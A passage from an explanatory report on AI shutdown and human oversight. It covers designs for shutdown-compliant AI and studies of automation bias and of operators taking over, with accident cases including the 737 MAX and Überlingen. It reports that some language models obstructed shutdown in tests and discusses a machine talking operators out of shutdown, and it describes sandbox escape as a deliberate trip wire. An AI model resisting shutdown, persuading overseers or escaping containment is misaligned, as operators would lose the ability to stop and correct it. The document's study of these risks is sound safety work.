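Both Thorstad and Benavoli and colleagues report that some language models have obstructed shutdown in tests. Researchers disagree about how far these results apply to other settings, but the results make it harder to assume that a capable model will accept shutdown by default.

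### Putting the shutdown command first

Benavoli and colleagues propose that the machine should compare options first by whether they comply with the shutdown command, and only then by how well they do the task, so no amount of task value can make up for disobeying. This is called lexical priority, after the way dictionaries order words by their first letter and then by their second.

Ranking compliance and task value separately avoids two problems with giving the AI a large bonus for obedience. The first is that any finite bonus fails when the work to be abandoned is worth more. Suppose the water plant's AI gets a bonus of 50 for complying, and each job it would have to abandon is worth 10. It complies when it has four jobs under way, but with six it gains more by carrying on. The second problem arises if the bonus is infinite. Every option that earns it is then worth infinity, so the AI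 can no longer tell a good way of doing its job from a bad one.

The machine also has to value following the command it received. If it valued being off regardless of the command, it would try to cause a shutdown when nobody wanted one. Benavoli and colleagues warn that a machine may not learn to follow commands from examples. If most of its training examples come from situations where people wanted it to keep running, and the data don't record the command, it will learn to value running. They therefore suggest building the priority on compliance into the machine and letting it learn only the task from data.

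They assume that the human gives the shutdown command without error, even if she makes mistakes about the task. They also assume that something else can take over safely, such as a qualified pilot who is ready to fly when the autopilot goes off. This makes a strict priority more workable for shutdown than for a rule such as "do not kill", which, taken literally, would forbid driving because every journey carries some risk of a fatal accident.

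The model does not rule out persuasion. It fixes the human's command before the machine chooses, and obeying "keep running" scores the same as obeying "shut down". A machine that could influence the command would therefore favour whichever one let it achieve more of its task, which would usually be "keep running". It would never disobey the operator, but it would have a reason to talk her out of pressing the button. Benavoli and colleagues leave open how to build their scheme into real systems.

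### Making shutdown the goal

*Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) considers giving an AI the primary goal of being shut down. The idea builds on *Shutdown-seeking AI* (Goldstein and Robinson, 2024), which argues that developers could implement such a goal with reinforcement learning and use it as a trip wire for dangerous abilities. Developers give the AI useful work as a secondary goal and make shutdown hard enough to reach that a weak AI gives up and does the work. An AI more capable than they expected reaches the shutdown button and turns itself off.

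In Conitzer's design, the AI runs inside two nested sandboxes, software enclosures that limit what it can do. The outer sandbox is as strong as possible, while the inner one is deliberately weaker and has the shutdown button just outside it. Any ability that worries the developers should give the AI a way out of the inner sandbox. For instance, if they worry about the AI getting unrestricted web access, they can set up a public page that shuts it down when it visits. If they worry about manipulation, they can include puzzles about what other people are thinking, which should be easier than manipulating someone.

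Conitzer states four assumptions under which developers would never create a dangerous AI:

1. For every dangerous level of ability, some lower level is already enough to escape the inner sandbox.
2. The developers will test an AI at a level between the two before they build a dangerous one.
3. That AI will escape and press the button immediately.
4. The developers will then stop building stronger AIs.

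The proof is that before developers could build a dangerous AI, they would have tested a weaker one that shut itself down, and they would have stopped there. Conitzer calls the assumptions strong and uses them to show where the plan could fail. Developers might overlook a dangerous ability, or a new model might skip past the safe range. The AI might delay its shutdown to finish other work, or build more AIs to make sure it stays off. After a shutdown, a company might strengthen the inner sandbox and try again.

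The earlier objection about excessive rewards applies here too. Soares and colleagues warn that a machine that wants someone to press its button may do deliberate harm to make that happen. Conitzer proposes making the button the quickest and easiest way for the machine to get shut down. That is plausible for an AI in a laboratory, where a shutdown does little harm. It suits a water plant badly, because a controller that achieves its goal by turning itself off will cause spurious shutdowns, and the town will depend on the fallback each time. Conitzer raises a similar worry about an AI that people have depended on for years and that one day reaches the button.

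### What developers ask of their models

In September 2026, Microsoft published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct that requires its models to accept shutdown (THE Journal, *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*, 2026). The draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task, and models must fail at a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, and it plans to use a revised version to guide development from 2027.

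The ranking resembles lexical priority in plain English, and it goes further than the off-switch game because the model must accept a stop even when it is confident that the stop is a mistake. But a written rule doesn't determine what a model learns. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a legal study of how societies stop dangerous systems, finds real progress in engineering work on machines that resist stopping, but no robust solution. A plant considering buying a model trained under such a code could ask the vendor how many training examples included a stop command during a valuable task, and how often the model obeyed when it had good reason to think the operator was wrong.

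## Experiments on people who must take over or stop a system

The water plant's accident rates were based on the assumption that the operator misses one demand in ten. Experimenters have put drivers, radiologists and other people in a similar position and measured how they respond. Some groups missed fewer than one demand in ten, and others missed more than half of the machine's errors.

### Bainbridge's argument

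Much of this research follows from Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about process plants and flight decks. Designers automate what they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator, who mostly watches the automation and takes over when it fails. Bainbridge argued that good automation leaves people badly prepared for both tasks.

Taking over requires skills that fade without use. An experienced operator moves a process to a new setting with a few well-timed actions, while a beginner overshoots and has to correct. Someone who has spent years watching a machine do the job may perform like a beginner again, and she will have to take over when something has gone wrong and the process needs unusual handling. Experiments rarely last long enough to show this loss of skill, which is easier to find in service records.

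She will also lack a current picture of the process. Bainbridge noted that operators of manual plants might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who has to take over from a machine immediately doesn't have that time. The automation can also hide problems. If a filter at the water plant slowly clogs, the AI may keep the flow steady by speeding up the pumps, and the operator sees normal flow until the pumps reach full speed.

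Checking the machine's decisions is even harder, because companies install computers to decide faster or better than the people who must then check them. Bainbridge thought the operator could judge only whether the results looked acceptable. The most successful systems may need the most spending on operator training, because they rarely need help and so give operators little practice.

### How long drivers take to respond

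The largest body of data on taking over comes from driving. In a typical study, a volunteer sits in a simulator while an automated car drives. Then the car signals the volunteer to take over, or a hazard appears, and the researchers measure how long the volunteer takes to brake, steer or press a button. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 such studies, with 4,556 participants in total.

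Across 520 reported averages, the mean takeover time was 2.72 seconds. The averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, partly because the tasks were so different. In one study, people braked for a bright red stop sign after 0.87 seconds. In another, the car counted down from 60 seconds and people took over after nearly 20 seconds, presumably because they saw no need to hurry.

The standard deviation of 1.45 seconds that Zhang and colleagues report measures how much the averages differ between experimental conditions. A designer needs to know how much individual drivers differ within one condition, which this figure does not directly measure. The spread among drivers within a condition was 0.24 seconds in the stop-sign study and 9.3 seconds in the countdown study. Conditions in which the average driver was slower generally also had a wider spread, with a correlation of 0.82.

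The slowest drivers matter most because they are the ones who crash. Suppose drivers have 7 seconds before a collision and take 2.7 seconds on average to respond. Suppose also that their response times follow a log-normal distribution, which has a long tail of slow responses. If the standard deviation is 1 second, about one driver in 440 responds too late. If it is 2 seconds, about one in 26 does, even though the average is the same.

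Even a full set of times can leave out the worst cases. Zhang and colleagues decline to recommend a safe time budget because some participants never reacted and the reported means exclude them. If one driver in 100 is asleep and never responds, the lower of the two failure rates rises from one in 440 to about one in 80, while the published average stays at 2.7 seconds.

They also compared pairs of conditions within the same studies, which gives a better idea of cause and effect:

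| Comparison | Average change in mean takeover time |
|---|---|
| More time available before the hazard | 1.35 s slower |
| Using a handheld device | 1.33 s slower |
| Eyes closed beforehand, instead of alert with no other task | 1.19 s slower |
| Second takeover instead of the first | 1.00 s faster |
| Request by sound instead of a visual signal alone | 1.41 s faster |
| Any request instead of none | 0.58 s faster |

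The figures for closed eyes and for sound come from five or fewer studies each. Several studies found that drivers with little time to take over responded quickly but braked or steered dangerously hard.

### Watching for something that rarely happens

Most of these drivers got a warning. It is harder for an operator to notice a fault without one, and psychologists have studied that task since Norman Mackworth's laboratory experiments of 1948. In the best-known test, people watched a pointer step round a blank dial for two hours and had to report its occasional double jumps. The longer they watched, the more jumps they missed, an effect called the vigilance decrement.

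Bainbridge put the limit of effective watching at about half an hour, even for highly motivated people. Later work suggests that attention starts to decline sooner. *A review of cyber vigilance tasks for network defense* reports that the decline usually begins within 15 minutes, and after as little as 8 in demanding tasks. *Neurophysiological Vigilance Characterisation and Assessment* cites an experiment in which detection fell by 15 per cent during 30 minutes of a monotonous task.

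*Neural signatures of vigilance decrements predict behavioural errors before they occur* explains that people respond more slowly to rare targets than to frequent ones and miss more of them. Researchers disagree about why performance falls over time. One theory is that sustained attention uses up mental resources, in which case the operator needs a break. Another is that boredom lets the mind wander, in which case she may need more to do.

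Detections can also fall for two different reasons, which Klein and Feltmate (2025) separate with signal detection theory in *The vigilance decrement*. The watcher may have become worse at telling real signals from harmless ones, or more reluctant to report anything. Suppose that at the start of a shift the water plant's operator catches 90 per cent of real faults and raises a false alarm on 10 per cent of harmless fluctuations. Three hours later she catches only 70 per cent of faults. If her false alarms have fallen to 2 per cent, she can still tell the two apart as well as before but wants stronger evidence before she reports a fault. If they are still at 10 per cent, she has become worse at telling them apart. A manager who punishes needless stops could make her more reluctant to report, and more rest would not fix that.

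Bainbridge proposed using an automatic alarm to monitor the system, but this leaves the problem of who notices when the alarm breaks. Making operators write down readings every hour is an old way of keeping them attentive, but Bainbridge observed that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

### When the machine gives a wrong answer

People who are paying attention can still fail to correct a machine's mistakes if they believe it. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) explains that automation bias leads to errors of commission, when people follow wrong advice, and errors of omission, when they miss a problem the machine did not flag. Researchers now often measure both in mammography, because later tests can establish which patients had cancer.

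In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on the standard BI-RADS scale. A supposed AI system suggested a rating for each. Its first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists gave the correct rating 82.3 per cent of the time when the suggestion was right and 45.5 per cent when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 79.7 and 19.8 per cent.

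The experiment used no real AI. The researchers wrote the suggestions themselves, and these were wrong far more often than a commercial product's should be. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, therefore warns against applying the percentages directly to practice. The experiment also compared right suggestions with wrong ones, so it can't show how the same radiologists would have done without AI.

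*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) fills that gap using a commercial product. Ten readers from Britain's national breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms alone and then again six weeks later with AI. The set included 14 cancers that the AI had missed. The median reader caught 71 per cent of these alone, but only 39 per cent when the AI showed nothing suspicious. Eye tracking showed slightly less searching with the AI, at 0.44 fixations per second instead of 0.47.

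False alarms had the opposite effect. On 14 healthy cases that the AI wrongly flagged, the median reader correctly cleared 39 per cent with the AI, up from 21 per cent without it. Seeing a mark in the wrong place may have helped readers to dismiss it, but practice could also have contributed, because everyone read the images without AI first. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) reports that the readers had little previous experience with AI. They might learn its weaknesses with use.

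If the water plant's operator missed 61 per cent of demands, as the median mammogram reader did when the AI flagged nothing, two demands a year would cause an accident about every ten months instead of every five years. Reading a mammogram is harder than noticing an alarm, so the figure does not apply to the plant. But an operator whose only warning is the AI's own display is in much the same position as these readers, and a miss rate of one in ten then looks optimistic.

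One obvious fix is to make the AI flag more, but readers then take longer. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that median reading time in the same study rose from 25 seconds with no marks to 34 seconds with four or more.

Experience protects people from wrong AI advice more in some studies than in others. In a 2025 experiment, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked at 20 brain scans with and without AI. When the AI marked an aneurysm that wasn't there, inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable 23.3 per cent of the time, compared with 63.3 per cent without AI. The rate fell from 60 to 46.7 per cent for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 63.3 per cent for very experienced readers. Each percentage comes from only 30 readings. In Milan, radiologists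 followed deliberately wrong advice in about a third of cases, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *Women's Imaging Insider*.

These findings don't show that AI makes radiologists worse overall. Taib and colleagues deliberately included 28 AI errors in a set of 60 cases to study errors. In an experiment that the radiology society RSNA reported in 2025, 12 radiologists read examinations from 150 women, half with cancer, and detected cancer more accurately with AI than without.

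### Two error rates

An operator can fail to override a wrong output or can override a correct one. Any study of overrides should report the rates of both errors, because an operator could avoid the first entirely by rejecting every output, or the second by accepting every output.

Dratsch and colleagues' results approximate both well. Readers who gave a wrong rating must have overridden the suggestion if it was right. If it was wrong, they had usually failed to override it, though some may have rejected it and chosen another wrong category.

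| Readers | Wrong after a wrong suggestion | Wrong after a right suggestion | Reader improves on the AI only if its accuracy is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80.2% | 20.3% | 49% |
| Moderately experienced | 75.2% | 18.7% | 57% |
| Very experienced | 54.5% | 17.7% | 72% |

The last column follows from the other two. Let a be the AI's accuracy, m the rate of missed overrides and n the rate of needless ones. The reader corrects a share (1 − a)(1 − m) of all cases and spoils a share a × n. She improves on the AI if the first is larger, which means

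a < (1 − m) / (1 − m + n)

For very experienced readers, this is 0.455/0.632, or 72 per cent. If the AI were right 95 per cent of the time and the readers' error rates stayed the same, they would correct about 2 cases in 100 and spoil about 17. The rates would probably change, though, because people who see an AI succeed more often tend to overrule it less. The readers would then spoil fewer good answers but also miss more bad ones.

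Researchers can measure automation bias more strictly by asking people for their own answer before they see the machine's. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathology, describes counting only the cases in which a person switched from a right answer to the machine's wrong one. This excludes people who would have been wrong anyway. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) also asked for an answer first when it compared the United States Military Academy at West Point with the general public. It measured automation bias of 3.9 and 9.0 per cent in the two groups, far below the rates in mammography. The tasks are too different to say how much of the gap comes from answering first, and the experiment did not cover errors of omission.

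### When the pair does worse than the machine

If needless overrides outnumber useful ones, giving a person the final decision makes the result worse. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, looked for this effect in 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. In more than 95 per cent of the systems they studied, the AI gave input and the person made the final decision, so the results bear directly on overrides.

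Differences are expressed in standard deviations (Hedges' g) so that results from unlike tasks can be combined. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.23). The pair beat both when the person was better than the AI (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI when the AI was better (g = −0.54).

One set of experiments used the same interface and an equally accurate AI for different tasks:

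| Task | AI alone | Person alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in photographs | 73% | 81% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the machine. For example, people who are bad at telling fake reviews from real ones can't tell which of the AI's answers to reject. This weakens the case for overrides as a safeguard, because as the AI gets stronger, its overseer becomes less likely to know when it is wrong.

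The pattern has held since the move to generative AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier review. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (g = −0.35). The second figure comes from only 171 of 1,955 comparisons, because most experimenters did not test the AI alone.

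These averages are weaker evidence about rare disasters. Suppose the water plant's operator needlessly changes 50 good chlorine doses by a trivial amount and blocks one that would have poisoned the town. If every decision is scored equally, she does worse than the AI, yet the town is much better off with her there. To test an override as a safeguard, researchers would have to weight each error by its harm and include enough dangerous errors to measure how often people catch them.

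### Remedies with trial data

In the driving studies, giving people more warning helps. Zhang and colleagues cite an earlier review in which drivers with 3 seconds available took over in 1.14 seconds on average, and drivers with 7 seconds took over in 3.04. The longer warning made drivers 1.9 seconds slower but left them 2.1 more seconds to spare. One reviewer judged that less than 7 seconds was too little for a fully distracted driver, and another that 10 seconds seemed adequate. Warnings that people can hear or feel also work better than ones they have to see.

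Another approach is to make people think before they see the machine's answer. *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (2026) recounts a 2021 test of such designs by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos. Deciding first reduced overreliance, but people preferred and trusted the designs that did not require this. A vendor that chooses its interface by customer satisfaction would therefore tend to choose the less safe one.

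Whether extra work helps or hinders an operator depends on when she has to do it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed an AI's annotations. They corrected fewer of its mistakes when a correction took extra work, and also when they had a favourable view of AI. At the water plant, asking the operator to estimate the dose before she sees the AI's figure might help. Making her fill in a form each time she overrides the AI would probably do harm.

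Checking everything is not a good substitute. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, gave four groups of three people 20 minutes to check an AI's marking of 82 exam answers, or less than 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. These design workshops had no comparison group, so they show how people experienced the work but not which method catches the most errors.

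The evidence on explanations is mixed. Vaccaro and colleagues' 2024 analysis found no significant effect of explanations on how well people and AI performed together. In 2026 they found larger gains over people working alone when the AI explained itself, but this is a correlation across studies that differed in many other ways. *Trusting the Tool* cites research that may reconcile the results by showing that explanations can increase overreliance, but reduce it when checking the AI's answer is easy compared with doing the task. For example, the operator can look at the river if the plant's AI explains a high dose by pointing to cloudy river water, but she can only judge whether the explanation sounds convincing if it cites a pattern in 40 sensor readings.

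Practice with takeovers helps in the short term. Drivers responded about a second faster the second time, a gain of more than a third of the overall average response time, but they often faced the same scenario in the same session. That shows little about an operator who last practised months ago. Bainbridge recommended a short period of manual control in every shift or, failing that, simulator practice that teaches general strategies, because nobody can rehearse a fault they haven't thought of. Bainbridge also thought it would be a mistake to make the real computer fail more often to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting it.

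### Does oversight wear out the overseer?

All these experiments measure a person at one moment. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that, over time, "oversight degrades the overseer". The paper is about AI agents, which carry out long tasks and ask the user for permission along the way. Users face more material than they can read, approve one request after another and gradually stop checking them. Meanwhile, they get less practice at the work, so they become less able to recognise a bad plan.

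Mitchell and colleagues also describe a feedback loop. Developers may treat a user's approval as a sign of success and train the agent on it. If tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, training will favour smooth summaries and simplified plans, which are even easier to approve without thought. This can happen without anyone intending it, as long as users sometimes approve incorrect work.

Their paper is a position paper and reports no new trial. It relies on Bainbridge, research on automation and early studies of AI users, including one that measured reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. That result does not show that overseers catch fewer errors after six months. Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, while an agent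 takes actions that the user must authorise as they happen. This is a good reason to expect overseeing an agent to be harder, but only a long trial could show whether people adapt to it.

Gaube and colleagues offer a more hopeful framework, developed from a 2025 seminar at Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science. They judge oversight by whether it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm, and distinguish three increasingly demanding ways to achieve this. In a handover, the person takes over when the AI fails, as in the driving studies. In error detection, the person finds and overrides bad outputs, as the radiologists had to. In synergy, the person and the AI together do better than either alone. Vaccaro and colleagues found this to be uncommon when the AI is the stronger of the two. A plant that needs only a safe handover should not have to prove synergy, and evidence that a person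 can achieve one of the three is not evidence that they can achieve the others.

Fatigue and the habit of approving outputs mostly weaken real-time checks of single outputs. People who look for patterns over weeks, like the clinical lead in the head-scan example, can still catch what those checks miss if the harm develops slowly enough. Gaube and colleagues applied their framework on paper to four fields, including air traffic control and insulin delivery, but did not measure whether it helped overseers catch more errors.

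The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Mitchell and colleagues also propose remedies, including breaks, rotation, regular work without AI and asking for the user's view first. Gaube and colleagues accept that real-time oversight may be infeasible for systems of several interacting agents. It is still unclear whether better design can offset the decline. A trial could test this by assigning some overseers to an ordinary approval screen and others to a redesigned one, planting errors in the agents' work for a year and comparing how many each group caught.

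One of Mitchell and colleagues' suggestions, planting errors, seems to conflict with Bainbridge's warning about artificial failures. The conflict is smaller if overseers know that some errors are tests and learn afterwards which ones, because they can then discount the planted errors when judging the agent's reliability. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge another risk, that employers will use the scores to rate staff, who will then work to pass the tests.

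### What simulators and volunteers leave out

Of the 129 studies that Zhang and colleagues combined, only five used a real car. People in a simulator know they can't be hurt, so they may respond more slowly than they would on a road. They also know they are in an experiment on automated driving, which may make them more alert. We can't assume that these two biases cancel out. Zhang and colleagues think that simulator studies may still correctly show which conditions make drivers respond faster or slower, even if the measured times are inaccurate.

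Errors are also unrealistically frequent in these experiments. The AI was wrong in nearly half of the cases that readers saw in Taib and colleagues' study, and in almost a third of the later cases in Dratsch and colleagues' study. An operator may see a dangerous error once in several years. People are more likely to miss things they rarely see, so experiments with frequent errors could make overseers look better than they would be at work.

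Volunteers are also a poor guide to how professionals behave. In the 2026 analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, people recruited through online task sites gained less from AI than other participants. Professionals have skills, colleagues and reputations to protect, as well as quotas, night shifts and managers who ask why production stopped. Few laboratory studies give participants a reason to hesitate before stopping the system, although hesitation can be the main cause of delay at a real plant.

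Small samples limit the conclusions even when the participants are the right people. If ten of the water plant's operators each faced one surprise failure in a simulator and all ten stopped the AI in time, the result would show with 95 per cent confidence only that the miss rate is below about 26 per cent. Showing that it is below 10 per cent would take 29 such drills without a miss.

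## Accident investigations in which a stop or override mattered

Unlike experiments, accident investigations cover people, such as airline pilots and traders, who faced a rare failure on an ordinary day while they had other work to do. They also show what the people who designed or certified a stop had assumed about its operators.

Of the five cases here, only the Cruise robotaxi used AI, meaning software that learns from data. The flight software of the Boeing 737 MAX, the collision warning at Überlingen and Knight Capital's trading software were conventional automation, which follows rules written by engineers. The escalator near Boston was a motor with a stop button. The other four cases are still relevant to AI because someone has to notice a problem, act on it and bring the process to a safe state, whatever kind of system is running.

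### The Boeing 737 MAX, 2018 and 2019

The 737 MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, and in some conditions they push its nose up. Boeing countered this with software called MCAS, which turns the horizontal tail to bring the nose down. NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a report from the American accident investigation board, describes the version of MCAS that Boeing first delivered. It came on only while a pilot was flying by hand with the wing flaps retracted. Two sensors measured the angle at which the wings met the air, and a high reading from one was enough to trigger MCAS.

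Pilots could stop or reverse the tail's movement with switches on their control wheels. If the sensor still read high, MCAS moved the tail again five seconds later. To prevent this, pilots had to use a different pair of switches, the stabiliser cut-outs, which disconnected the tail's electric motor. This also disabled the switches on the control wheels, so the crew then had to move the tail by hand.

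On the flight before the first crash, the cut-out switches worked. The Lion Air aircraft's left sensor read about 20 degrees higher than its right one, and the stall warning shook the captain's control column for the whole flight. After several nose-down movements, the crew noticed that the tail was moving by itself. The captain set the switches to cut-out. When he returned them to normal, the problem came back almost at once, so he cut the motor out for the rest of the flight. After landing, he told an engineer about disagreeing airspeed and altitude readings and a pressure warning light, but the NTSB's list of what he reported does not include the tail movement.

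On 29 October 2018, a different crew took off from Jakarta in the same aircraft with the same fault. Once the flaps were in, MCAS pushed the nose down for 10 seconds. The crew reversed it, and about five seconds later MCAS pushed the nose down again. They extended the flaps for almost two minutes, which kept MCAS off, and then retracted them. Over the next six minutes, MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times. The crew countered each push with the switches on their control wheels, but only partly for the last few. The aircraft crashed about twelve minutes after take-off, according to the *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022) from the FAA, the American aviation regulator. All 189 people on board died.

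Nine days later, the regulator ordered a change to the flight manual. Pilots facing this fault were now to set the switches to cut-out and leave them there for the rest of the flight.

Shortly after Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 left Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019, the reading from its left angle-of-attack sensor jumped to 74.5 degrees, 59.2 degrees above the right one. MCAS, an automated flight-control system, pushed the nose down for nine seconds, and the captain partly countered it. After a second push, which he countered fully, the pilots discussed the cut-out switches for the electric motor that adjusts the tail, then apparently used them. But the tail was still set too far nose-down, so they had to keep pulling on the control column to stay level. About 32 seconds before impact, the flight recorder registered two brief nose-up movements of the motor, which suggests that someone had switched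 it back on. Five seconds later, MCAS pushed the nose down again. The aircraft crashed about six minutes after take-off, killing all 157 people aboard.

The two crews had trouble at different steps of the stop. The Lion Air pilots countered each movement of the tail but never identified the fault that called for the cut-out switches. The Ethiopian pilots identified it and cut MCAS off, but could not return the aircraft to a safe state. The switches left the tail where MCAS had put it, and the pilots could no longer move it back electrically. The invented water plant has the same weakness if its backup controller keeps dosing at the AI's last setting.

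Boeing had assumed that pilots would respond faster and more clearly than they did. The NTSB found that the company's safety assessment relied on pilots recognising an unwanted movement of the tail, acting on it immediately and following the procedure they had memorised. Boeing therefore rated the hazard "major", two ranks below "catastrophic". The regulator's guidance allowed these assumptions, and Boeing used them for all its models.

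Boeing tested the assumptions in a simulator by making the tail move, but it did not simulate the faulty sensor that could cause the movement. The test pilots therefore had one problem to deal with, while the accident crews also had a shaking control column and conflicting airspeed and altitude readings. Most of the earlier experiments with drivers have a similar gap, because they gave people one clear signal to take over.

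The NTSB recommended that manufacturers assess how pilots respond to all the alerts that a fault can produce at once, and that aircraft help pilots see which action is most urgent. Boeing also revised MCAS so that it reads both sensors, does not operate if they differ by 5.5 degrees or more, and operates only once unless the problem has completely gone away (Shepardson, 2019). The sensors differed by 20 or 59 degrees on the three flights, so the revised version would not have operated on any of them. The FAA's review (2022) lists the reliance on one sensor, the repeated commands and how far MCAS could move the tail among the safety issues. With the changes to MCAS, crews will need the cut-outs less often, which is a more dependable remedy than expecting them to react faster.

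### The Überlingen collision, 2002

Airliners carry a collision warning system called TCAS, which works independently of air traffic control. It first alerts a crew to nearby traffic. If the danger grows, it issues a resolution advisory, an instruction to climb or descend. The TCAS units on two aircraft coordinate, so that one crew receives an instruction to climb and the other to descend. The pilots must fly the manoeuvre themselves.

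On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev with 69 people on board and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft with two pilots were both flying at 36,000 feet near Überlingen in southern Germany. Their paths crossed at a right angle. BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), from the German accident investigation bureau, gives this sequence in Universal Time:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 21:34:42 | TCAS alerts both crews to traffic |
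| 21:34:49 | The controller in Zurich begins telling the Tupolev to descend |
| 21:34:56 | TCAS instructs the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend; the Tupolev has begun to descend |
| 21:35:03 | The controller repeats the instruction to the Tupolev |
| 21:35:10 | TCAS instructs the Boeing to descend faster |
| 21:35:19 | The Boeing's crew report a TCAS descent; the controller does not notice |
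| 21:35:24 | TCAS instructs the Tupolev to climb faster |
| 21:35:32 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet, and all 71 people die |

Three seconds after the warning sounded in the Tupolev, the copilot pointed out that TCAS was telling the crew to climb. The captain replied that the controller was "guiding us down". The copilot questioned the descent, and raised the matter again when TCAS issued an instruction to climb faster. But the copilot had no official role on that flight and got no support. The Tupolev's operations manual gave air traffic control the highest priority in avoiding collisions. International rules on this were incomplete and partly contradictory, and the crew had never practised with TCAS in a simulator because their airline's simulators did not have it.

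The Zurich controller was working alone at two desks while a colleague rested, a practice that managers had tolerated for years. Maintenance that night had removed the visual conflict warning from the screen and cut the main telephone lines. A controller in Karlsruhe saw the danger about two minutes before the collision and tried to call Zurich, but could not get through. The Zurich controller saw the Tupolev start to descend, assumed the conflict was resolved and turned to a delayed Airbus. TCAS did not send its instructions to the ground, so the controller could not see that it had told the Tupolev to climb.

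The aircraft collided because the Boeing's crew followed TCAS while the Tupolev's crew followed the controller. Either set of instructions would probably have prevented the collision if both crews had followed it. The TCAS instructions would have sent one aircraft up and the other down. The controller's instruction came too late to guarantee the required separation, but both aircraft had descended about 1,100 feet by the time they collided. If the Boeing had stayed level, as the controller expected, the Tupolev would have passed about that far beneath it.

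The failure was in the decision to act on the warning. In October 2002, BFU recommended that international rules require pilots to follow TCAS even against a controller's instruction, unless doing so would be too dangerous. The rules now give TCAS that priority. The bureau later recommended that TCAS also send its instructions to the controller automatically, and that Zurich always have at least two controllers on active duty.

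### When should people overrule the machine?

The principle that AI should support human decisions rather than override them seems to fit the 737 MAX crashes, where the automation was wrong and the pilots needed a better way to overrule it. In the Überlingen collision, however, the automation was right, and a captain overruled it on an air traffic controller's instruction. A rule that people prevail whenever they disagree with a machine gives the right result for the 737 MAX but contributes to 71 deaths at Überlingen. A rule that the machine always prevails would be just as bad, because it would favor the faulty automation on the 737 MAX.

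Access to better information explains part of the difference between the MCAS accidents and the Überlingen collision. MCAS acted on one faulty sensor, while the pilots could see that the instruments on the two sides of the cockpit disagreed. At Überlingen, TCAS had better information than the controller because the two aircraft were exchanging data directly. The controller's radar display updated more slowly than the BFU, the German accident investigation agency, considered acceptable. The BFU asked for updates at least every eight seconds, which is more than a fifth of the time between the TCAS instruction and the collision.

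The time available to the crew also matters. The Tupolev's crew had 36 seconds to weigh two contradictory instructions and manoeuvre a large aircraft. The Lion Air crew had about six minutes after retracting the flaps for the second time, although MCAS kept interrupting them.

The harm from wrongly following the machine also differs greatly. An airliner that climbs because of a false collision warning usually does little more than burn some fuel and leave its assigned altitude, but one that keeps lowering its nose because of a false sensor reading will hit the ground. A machine's instruction deserves more automatic obedience when following it by mistake does little harm.

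Finally, an override by one crew can defeat a coordinated manoeuvre. TCAS had already instructed the Boeing to descend as part of a manoeuvre that required the Tupolev to climb. The Ethiopian pilots, by contrast, could cut out MCAS without asking anyone because no other aircraft depended on what it did.

In the cockpit at Überlingen, TCAS could only advise, so the decision remained under human control. That is little reassurance, because when the copilot and captain disagreed, the captain had the final say and chose wrongly.

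Both remedies fit the weaker reading of the principle, in which people set limits in advance. Engineers changed MCAS so that it does not act when its sensors disagree. Aviation authorities required pilots to obey TCAS unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. Crews therefore don't have to work out from first principles, in an emergency, whether to follow a person's instruction or a machine's. The water plant could similarly let its operator make the final decision on the chlorine dose but not override the automatic stop that protects the pipes.

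### Knight Capital, 2012

Knight Capital was an American stockbroker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. One of its programs, an order router, split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent those to the exchanges. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the settlement order from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), describes what happened when the company updated this program.

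In late July 2012, a technician copied new software to seven of the eight servers in Knight's router but missed the eighth, which still contained a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2005, the company had moved the code that counted how many shares it had already traded, and nobody checked whether the old function still worked without it. The new software reused the signal that had once switched on the old function. An order carrying that signal would therefore make the eighth server keep sending smaller orders without registering that it had bought or sold enough.

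The first signs were e-mails that an internal system began sending at 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, which named the router and the disused function. The system sent 97 of them to a group of employees before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed these e-mails as alarms, and staff generally did not read them when they arrived.

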